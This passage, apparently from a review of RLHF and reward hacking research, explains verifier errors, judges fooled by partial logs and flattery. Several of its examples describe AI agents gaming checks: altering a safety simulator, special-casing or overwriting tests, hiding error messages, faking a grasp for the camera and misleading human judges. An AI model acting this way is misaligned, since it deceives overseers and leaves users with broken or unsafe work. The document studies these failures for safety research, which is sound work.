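Here v is roughly the true value of pursuing an unrelated goal, and the KL term compares two coins whose chances of heads are the threshold and v. The term p_att is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most easily attained outcome, averaged over possible environments. The scorer has to rank a safe outcome first among whatever turns out to be possible, because any one safe outcome will probably be unattainable. This means scoring about 1/p_att outcomes correctly.

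If the threshold is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If p_att is one in a billion, the scorer then needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so getting them from comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons, which is not realistic.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a serious blackout much more likely. The developer could close this loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

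The result depends mostly on the premise that outcomes have unrelated values, which is hard to accept. Someone who wants to avoid a blackout in one town also wants to avoid one in the next. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same value. The lower bound then depends on how often an agent can reach a group. They argue that this is no easier than reaching a single outcome, but that assumes all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. This assumption seems wrong for a group as broad as "the grid keeps running safely", since a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it. With p_att close to 1, the lower bound falls to about two bits, which is too low to show that the task is difficult.

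The bound also covers every source of information about people's wishes, including the text that a reward model's base model was trained on before any comparisons. The 2.3 billion bits in the example is about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, but those estimates also depend on how well values generalise.

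The other premises describe an agent unlike most current systems. Developers can revise a scorer as they watch a policy act, which Marklund and colleagues propose as a remedy. Many systems are also trained for a limited time and then used with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system behaves as though it were still maximising its old score.

They also prove a more hopeful result about limiting capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns the usual RLHF objective, with λ in place of 1/β and the best of the uninformed policies as the starting point. However tight the limit on a scorer's information, some scorer within that limit and some λ above zero let the agent do better than any uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof does not show how large the improvement is or how to find λ.

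The paper gives a good reason not to let a very capable agent maximise a score that nobody will revise, but much less reason to expect catastrophe when a scorer generalises well or developers limit training.

### How wrongly accepted answers multiply

When a programmed check provides the reward, the spread of errors can be tracked exactly, because the check either accepts or rejects each answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of hacks among accepted answers. The average reward is p whatever q is, so the reward does not penalize a rise in q.

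They assume exact gradients and find that the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

p(1 − p) · [(h − c) · (c − n) + q‖h − c‖²]

where h, c and n are the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The hacked share grows when the sum in brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the term q‖h − c‖² hack bias. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more common they are, the more strongly training favours them. The other term, leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. When it is negative, it can outweigh the bias.

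How the policy represents its options therefore matters. If it has a separate logit for each of the three groups, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so hacks become more common relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of accepted answers. In the repair example, though, successful and failed repairs come from the same decision to attempt an honest repair, so any change that makes successes more common also makes failures more common, and leakage is zero. Hack bias then raises the share of special-cased programs from any starting level above zero.

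The number of correct answers can rise even as hacks make up a larger share of accepted answers, because the verifier may be accepting more of both. If p is the fraction of answers the verifier accepts and q is the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks, correctness falls when p times the growth of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth of p. In one simulation, correctness fell from the start when hacks were initially half of the accepted answers. It rose and then fell when they were initially 30%, and kept rising when they were initially 10%.

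They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The researchers first fitted the model to a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to make hacking easy, so these figures show how far the process can go but are little evidence of how often it happens.

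Accepted hacks can't be detected from the verifier's record alone. If the verifier accepts the same answers, training produces the same rewards and gradients whether all those answers are correct or some are hacks, so any alarm based on the rewards and gradients goes off equally often. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on this record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Someone who reads the answers and knows the purpose of the task has information that isn't in the record.

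### Limits, ensembles and fresh labels

A KL limit helps even when developers do not know where a scorer is wrong, but choosing a good limit requires some measure of true quality. Training may also restrain the policy more than the chosen limit would by itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, varied β and found that the policy's response levelled off at about half of what the formula for the optimum implies.

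Developers can instead try to repair the scorer. Wang and colleagues studied repairs that change how much a scorer values headers, lists and other features. They predicted that each feature would change in proportion to its covariance with the change in score, measured across replies to the same prompt. Across 36 of their training runs, their prediction explained 82% of the change in features such as length and formatting after 200 steps.

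Predicting whether a repair improves true quality was harder. The same method ranked the repairs almost correctly (rank correlation 0.94) by how much they changed the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the order had reversed for the scorers the researchers had deliberately altered, although three real upgrades kept their order. A short trial run can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong repair.

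Developers can use several reward models together, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If three models score one reply 5, 5 and 1 and another 3, 3 and 3, the first has the higher average, but a cautious developer who counts only the lowest score would prefer the second. Counting only the lowest score is a simple form of pessimism, which means lowering a score where the data leave it uncertain.

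Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which one of these methods, ensembles or pessimism, reduced overoptimization. They also cite a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, if the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough. But one of the cited papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on similar data can share an error, so they won't disagree about it. In the repair example, three copies of the same tests would all accept every special-cased program.

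Fresh labels can correct shared errors because they add information about the behaviour the policy has reached. Gao and colleagues used the fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this helps. If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each one, the final gold reward should rise by b · d · log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they did not test. Under this estimate, retraining does not reduce the loss from random noise. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which overoptimization persisted despite repeated rounds.

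Moya and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their digit task. They audited accepted answers to check whether they were correct, then added a correction to each update that made the hacks they found less likely. They removed the part of the correction that would have slowed the rise in the verifier's acceptance rate, so that reducing hacks would raise the number of correct answers. On new prompts, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter, compared with 2.2% without audits.

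Checking a quarter of all accepted answers would be expensive in a large training run. The audits in this experiment were also always right, whereas human auditors can miss problems that aren't visible in an answer. To catch programs that special-case the tests, auditors would have to examine the code, because running the same tests again would only repeat the error.

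## Actions the judge cannot see

New labels help only if the people who give them can tell what the policy did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case where they could not. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video clips. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A reward model that predicted people's judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this, because the people were wrong about what had happened.

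The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, but they could do so only because someone had noticed the trick. Such tricks are harder to notice when an agent works on a server and the judge sees only a log or a final message.

### Judging from a partial record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal model of such cases. The policy sees everything, but the judge sees only a record of each attempt, and several trajectories can leave the same record. After seeing record o, the judge believes with probability b(τ | o) that trajectory τ produced it. The judge's estimate of the return is

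R_est(o) = average of R(τ) over b(τ | o)

and the judge compares these estimates under the Bradley–Terry rule. A developer who runs ordinary RLHF on these choices treats them as comparisons of true returns. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the judge's estimate for each trajectory, up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest average estimate, which can be called its apparent value. Its true value is its average return. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same comparisons.

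The judge overestimates some trajectories and underestimates others. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over a policy's trajectories and use the averages to define two faults, both relative to a truly optimal policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if the judge overestimates it more and its apparent value is higher.
- A policy shows overjustification if the judge underestimates it less and its true value is lower.

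A policy is "deceptive" here if it systematically produces false beliefs because they raise its score, whether or not it intends to deceive. Overjustification is honest but wasteful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that at least one of these faults appears whenever the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best. The proof assumes that a given trajectory always leaves the same record, and it rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

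apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the policy must increase overestimation (deceptive inflation), reduce underestimation (overjustification), or both.

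### A log with a missing error

In one example, an agent installs software through a terminal and the judge reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a suffix that discards the command's error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the user loses a further r points, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

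If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the probability that the judge gives to a hidden failure. The judge's estimate is then

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

When the log shows the error, the judge knows that the return is −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which simplifies to

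h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 5, the judge's choices favour hiding errors until h reaches 50%. The table shows the consequences for a trusting judge and a suspicious one.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy after the driver | True value | Apparent value, h = 20% | Apparent value, h = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | try CUDA, log errors | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
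| 60% | stop | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 20% | try CUDA, log errors | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | try CUDA, hide errors | −5 | 1.4 | −3.4 |
| 20% | stop | 1 | −1 | −7 |

When CUDA usually installs successfully, the agent should try to install it and log any errors. This policy looks best to a suspicious judge, but hiding errors looks best to a trusting one, which leads to deceptive inflation.

Suspicion does not help when CUDA usually fails to install. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, but the suspicious judge takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The policy this judge rates highest attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the judge prefers a visible error to stopping. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 2 points worse off on average.

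Lang and colleagues also trained policies on the choices of simulated judges. In this example, the policies switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

A judge who knew the policy and environment exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no such errors on average. For example, if the agent always hid its errors, this judge would know that every driver-only log meant a hidden failure, so h would be 100%. Real judges do not know the policy, which also keeps changing during training.

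### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

A developer who knew what judges believe after seeing each record could try to infer the true returns from their choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the return function up to a constant, plus any change that both averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every record and could be produced by altering the rewards for individual situations.

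The CUDA example allows such changes. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command included the suffix, and its return is 11 either way. Suppose the judge considers both cases equally likely. Returns of 111 with the suffix and −89 without it also average 11, so the judge would make the same choices. Under those returns, the best policy always discards error messages. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential-based shaping, which leaves the best actions unchanged.

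In another example, the ambiguity disappears because the judge's choices and beliefs together determine the true return function. An agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully, and the user dislikes the long output that would confirm it. Under ordinary RLHF, however, skipping NumPy looks best if the judge is trusting, and the long output looks best if the judge is suspicious.

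Lang and colleagues tried the correction in two versions of each example. Ordinary RLHF found the optimal policy in none of the four cases, and the corrected method found it in three. In the remaining case, the policy from the corrected method still hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory left the return function ambiguous in that case.

If no ambiguity remains, the correction can work with approximate knowledge of the judge's beliefs, because small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Even approximate beliefs are harder to obtain, since they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every step of a complex program's run. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, but their tests used artificial judges whose beliefs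 they had specified themselves.

### Wrong answers that look right

A judge who could in principle inspect everything may lack the time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. It used small models that are now several generations old.

The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had the passage and three minutes per question. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on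 their own tests. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' decisions, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63).

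The table gives results for 250 questions per task. "Wrong answers approved" covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
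| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training. On the questions, the judges who saw answers from the policy trained on the specific reward model did worse than chance. The judges used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained policy, so less effort does not explain their errors.

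The trained policies' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, a model might defend one option and end by supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more persuasive. Incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and they could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote.

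Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After reviewing the code, they concluded that major bugs may account for much of the evidence. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues had checked their implementation by training on true correctness. This made answers more correct and misled judges far less often, which they took as a sign that the implementation worked.

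One failed replication removes most of the reason to rely on the exact error rates, though it does not establish whether the results of the other two experiments are correct. The critics do not deny that training on approval can reward a policy for misleading people, as had already happened with the robot hand. It is still uncertain how often ordinary training produces misleading behaviour in language models, and how strongly.

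### Judging before the consequences

Even a judge who sees everything a policy has done may not know what will come of it. A shopper who has just talked to a chatbot can rate the conversation, but not yet the television. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that rating conversations at this point rewards a chatbot for raising people's expectations. They distinguish two ways to value a conversation:

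- The foresight value is the user's average utility over what the user expects to happen.
- The hindsight value is the user's average utility over what a separate simulator predicts.

A false claim about a television directly raises the foresight value because it changes what the user expects. Liang and colleagues therefore have a simulator predict the outcome of the user's decision, and collect feedback only after the evaluator has seen that outcome. The claim can still affect which television the user buys, but if the simulator has no access to the conversation, the claim does not affect its prediction of how well that television will serve the user.

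The main experiment is set in an online shop. A customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. The chatbot sees a full table of features, while the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing gives the customer a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature gives −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gets 0.8.

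Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the results and compared the conversations. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons per task. With immediate feedback and PPO, the chatbot's ratings rose during training while the customer's true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when no product did. With simulated hindsight, both ratings and utility rose. The same contrast appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

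The researchers then tested two of the shop chatbots, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Participants asked questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure how often people regretted their decision.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
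|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got nearly the same first ratings, although one served people much worse. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The study is good evidence that real people can misjudge advice in this way, but it is weaker evidence about delay than it seems. The customers did not know the products' features, so the later information also filled that gap. Showing them the table of features before the first rating might have worked just as well. The study also tested hindsight only on short tasks with one decision and a clear result, and the feedback used for training came from a language model.

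Hindsight can itself mislead a judge into rewarding a lucky gamble, such as the delivery van's icy shortcut. A simulator can reduce this problem by showing many possible results of the same decision, but only if its probabilities are about right. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulator that does not receive its output. The chatbot can still learn to exploit the simulator's fixed mistakes, for example by recommending a brand whose faults the simulator leaves out.

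### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

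OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

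The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which looked good. If users approve of flattery, their ratings cannot reveal it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

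This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, without published measurements. Several things changed at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, so the account does not show how much the new reward contributed. It does show that a developer can follow real users' approval closely and still end up with a model it considers worse for them. Users could read the full replies when they rated them, but could not see the effect of being agreed with over weeks.

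OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later find out that advice was bad, but it will not help with mistakes they never discover or influence they come to like. The company also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, which makes the decision depend less on approval.

### Showing judges more and helping them check

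The most direct remedy for a hidden action is to let the judge see it. In the CUDA example, it would be enough to keep a record, outside the agent's control, of whether each command succeeded. The judge could then tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop, and hiding the failure would no longer look better. Like the white lines, this repair depends on someone knowing what to record, and training can still favour whatever remains out of view.

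More information also takes more time to read. The judges in the experiments by Wen and colleagues could see the whole passage or program and still made many mistakes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a small number of judgements based on everything, which take more effort to collect, with many easier ones based on partial records. They also note that their model leaves out the possibility that an agent may write the record itself. An agent that manages someone's savings could report gains while it loses money, and a longer report would not help.

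Developers can instead give the judge an assistant, such as a second model that criticises an answer, writes tests for a program or argues the opposing side in a debate. Reviewing this work in 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that most studies had not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, where judges need it most. The judge must also evaluate the assistant's criticism, and an assistant trained on the judge's approval may learn to be convincing instead of correct.

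The developer could also ask the policy what it did. A truthful answer would bring the judge close to seeing everything the policy did, and nobody would need to model the judge's beliefs. But the developer would need a way to get truthful answers about things the judge cannot check, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Rewarding answers that satisfy the judge would bring back the original difficulty, because a false answer can satisfy the judge as well as a true one.

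## What a policy learns from a rewarded outcome

Even if judges see everything that matters and make no mistakes, so that they reward only good outcomes, the policy can still learn something its developers did not intend. Training makes the whole attempt that led to a rewarded outcome more probable, including reasoning and habits that may lead to bad outcomes in later attempts.

### Honest answers that taught hacking

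In 2025, researchers tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it simple programming problems and showed it the test cases, one of which was always incorrect. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by special-casing the incorrect one.

The researchers first added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the problem. It told the model that it would get no reward unless it passed the tests, even if that meant special-casing. With this prompt, the model special-cased in 28% of its answers. The researchers then picked honest answers from batches of ten and used another language model to filter out any remaining hacks. They also read many of the answers and removed two or three special-cased programs that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest examples.

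The researchers then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased significantly more often than it had before training. When they kept the prompt during training, training on the same answers made the model special-case less, as expected.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the honest answers, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. For example, one problem required a program that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered working around it, then wrote the correct program. Training on that answer teaches the model to write correct code, but also to think about workarounds when nobody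 has suggested them.

Here is an invented example of how the second lesson can outweigh the first. Suppose a model special-cases in half of the answers where it considers doing so, and in no others. With the system prompt, it considers special-casing in 60% of its answers, so it special-cases in 30%. The other 70% are honest, and the model considered special-casing in 43% of those (30 out of every 70). Now suppose training on the honest answers brings a model's rate of considering special-casing to 43%, but lowers its chance of going through with it only from 50% to 30%.

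| Model, without the system prompt | Considers special-casing | Goes through with it | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom considers it, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The same model after training | 43% | 30% | 13% |
| Often considers it, before training | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| The same model after training | 43% | 30% | 13% |

The same honest answers raise hacking in one model and lower it in the other. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. All the models hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, presumably because training with it links thoughts of special-casing to the prompt that asked for them. In the invented example, much longer training would end the hacking, because the chance of going through with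 it would fall towards zero.

A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model's text passes on a trait through patterns that a reader would not notice. This works mainly between copies of the same model. Because the answers also affected other models, subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation, but it may have contributed to the effect on GPT-4o-mini, the model they affected most.

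A more direct test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, something in the code would have to be the cause. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it. They had seen the effect only in this task and in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked between an honest program and a special-cased one, so nobody had to judge which answers were hacks.

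They also reported that honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as special-cased answers with it. That comparison overstates the effect, because a model that sees the prompt during training can learn to hack only when told to. Special-cased answers without the prompt produced the most hacking.

The experiment used imitation, and ordinary reinforcement learning would probably not have had the same effect. Suppose the model that seldom considers special-casing is trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, with a reward of 1 for an honest program and 0 for a hack. Its average reward is 0.95, while answers that consider special-casing average 0.5. Those answers therefore have an advantage of −0.45, and training discourages them. Hacking rose in the experiment because the answers the model imitated came from a model given different instructions. The researchers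 say this is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But developers sometimes generate answers with a carefully written prompt and then train without it, to make the model behave as though the prompt were still there. The filtered answers can then teach the model more of the prompt's influence than the developers intended.

### Correct programs that also overwrite the tests

Something similar has happened in ordinary reinforcement learning, without any reasoning text or change of prompt. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with GRPO. The policy could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. The researchers knew exactly which attempts had cheated this way successfully without solving the problem. In one set of runs they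 removed all of those attempts from training, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs.

This happened because of how hacks were defined. A program that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem counted as correct and earned the full reward. A program that tried to overwrite the tests and failed stayed in the training data as an ordinary failure. The policy could therefore be rewarded for overwriting tests in programs that were correct anyway.

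Removing the hacks can even make overwriting the tests look like good behavior. In a hypothetical batch of 100 attempts, the policy overwrites the tests in 20, and a fifth of the programs are correct both in those 20 attempts and in the other 80.

| | Correct | Successful hacks | Other failures | Share correct | Share correct after removing hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tests alone | 16 | 0 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
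| Overwrites the tests | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20% | 50% |

Overwriting the tests doesn't make a program more likely to be correct. But removing the hacks discards most of the wrong programs that overwrote the tests and no others, so the overwriting attempts that remain are correct more often than the rest. If a correct program scores 1 and any other scores 0, the 88 remaining attempts average 0.23, while those that overwrote the tests average about 0.50, an advantage of about +0.27. If the researchers had kept the hacks and scored them 0, overwriting would have had no advantage, and a score below 0 would have discouraged it.

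Once the policy overwrites the tests every time, it hacks whenever its program is wrong and the overwriting works. At the rates in the table, 60 of every 100 attempts would be hacks and 20 would be correct. The training program would discard all 60 hacks but continue to reward overwriting the tests.

Wong and colleagues describe one such run, in which most of what was left after the removal was either correct programs that also overwrote the tests or failed attempts at hacking. They give much the same explanation, that without a penalty the policy never learns that hacking is the bad part. Removal probably helped, since hacking took over in every run where they did nothing about it.

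Whether these labels were perfect is debatable. They always matched the researchers' definition, but someone who read the code would object to a correct program that also rewrote its tests, and a stricter label would have caught it. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, a stricter label for the programs would not have helped, because the programs were clean.

### A coin at the end of the level

An older failure, goal misgeneralization, also occurs with correct rewards. The policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the policy often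 ran past it to the end. Every reward in training was for collecting the coin, but a policy that aimed only to reach the right end would have earned the same rewards.

A small calculation shows how a reward can teach both. Suppose the policy moves right with probability σ(w_coin · c + w_right · d), where σ is the logistic function, c is 1 if the coin lies to the right, and d is 1 if the level continues to the right. At the start w_coin is 1 and w_right is 0, so the policy attends only to the coin. In training c and d are always 1, and the policy moves right 73% of the time. When it does so and gets a reward, the gradient of the log-probability is the same for both weights:

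1 − 0.73 = 0.27

With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, w_coin rises to 1.27 and w_right to 0.27. Both weights rise by the same amount, even though the direction of the level had no influence on the move. In a new level where the coin is not to the right, the chance of moving right is now 57%, up from 50%, and further training raises it more.

Training on levels with the coin in different places fixes the CoinRun failure, because running right no longer earns the reward by itself. More varied training might not have prevented the other two failures, since neither depended on a new kind of situation. GPT-4o-mini hacked on problems just like those it had trained on, and Qwen3-4B began hacking during training.

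### The claim that reward is not the target

All three cases raise the question of what a policy aims at after training. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as a way to build agents that maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this description is misleading and has led people to worry about the wrong dangers.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He makes two claims:

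- Training will generally not produce agents whose main aim is reward.
- A reward function is a tool for changing the policy, and developers should not treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is.

To support the first claim, he supposes that a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and movements, so training strengthens ways of finding and binning rubbish. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that the button changes it. It could now press the button itself, but its training has not strengthened any interest in the button. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

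Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that aim for reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching goals. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

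Theorems also guarantee that some learning algorithms end with the best policy for a given reward, provided the agent explores every option thoroughly. No agent in the real world does so, since it would have to try everything at least once, including actions that would destroy it.

The second claim fits potential-based shaping, where a developer can reward diagnosing a fault without valuing diagnosis for its own sake. The claim accurately describes how a training program uses the reward. It goes too far if it means that a reward carries no information about quality, since developers who use RLHF fit the reward model to human judgements so that the reward will carry that information. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented under the essay that his paper had already distinguished the training objective from whatever the trained model pursues.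 He thought the remaining disagreement was largely about words.

### When score and task come apart

The first claim depends on how often reward and task completion diverge during training. In another comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, argued that a policy that understands the world well can do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour that approach over time. He wrote that the policy would settle on the task instead only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

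Lukas Finnveden added that with human feedback the mismatch is nearly constant, because a policy can almost always do slightly better by working out what the person will rate most highly.

These replies are right about the direction of the pressure, but its strength matters too. Suppose two policies act identically on 98% of tasks. On the other 2%, the one that aims at the score special-cases the tests and earns 1, while the one that aims at the task earns 0.6 on average. Their average rewards differ by only 0.008. Steve Byrnes, also commenting on the essay, pointed out that other features of training can outweigh such a small difference. One is regularization, which favours some policies for reasons unrelated to reward.

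Byrnes then described an agent that comes to care about the task and is clever enough to avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. This seems more plausible for a robot or an animal than for a language model in training, which doesn't choose its training problems, though it does choose what to attempt on each one.

Training can also produce behaviour that earns less reward than the policy could get. In a medical task that Wong and colleagues built, a correct answer earned 1 and agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earned 0.5. The policy still learned to agree with patients, perhaps because agreeing was easier to learn than medicine. The reward shaped this behaviour, but a policy skilled at seeking reward would be unlikely to choose it.

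### Agents that plan

Turner's argument applies better to a policy that reacts to each situation with whatever training has strengthened than to an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the best. In 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, such as PPO.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns a network that estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and uses the network to search ahead through possible moves. Critics of Turner argue that such a program does optimise its reward, because the deeper it searches, the less the network's errors matter, until its choices depend only on who wins. Such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Turner answered that the search relies on a learned estimate,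 which reflects what was correlated with reward in the past, and that this does not make the reward signal the program's goal.

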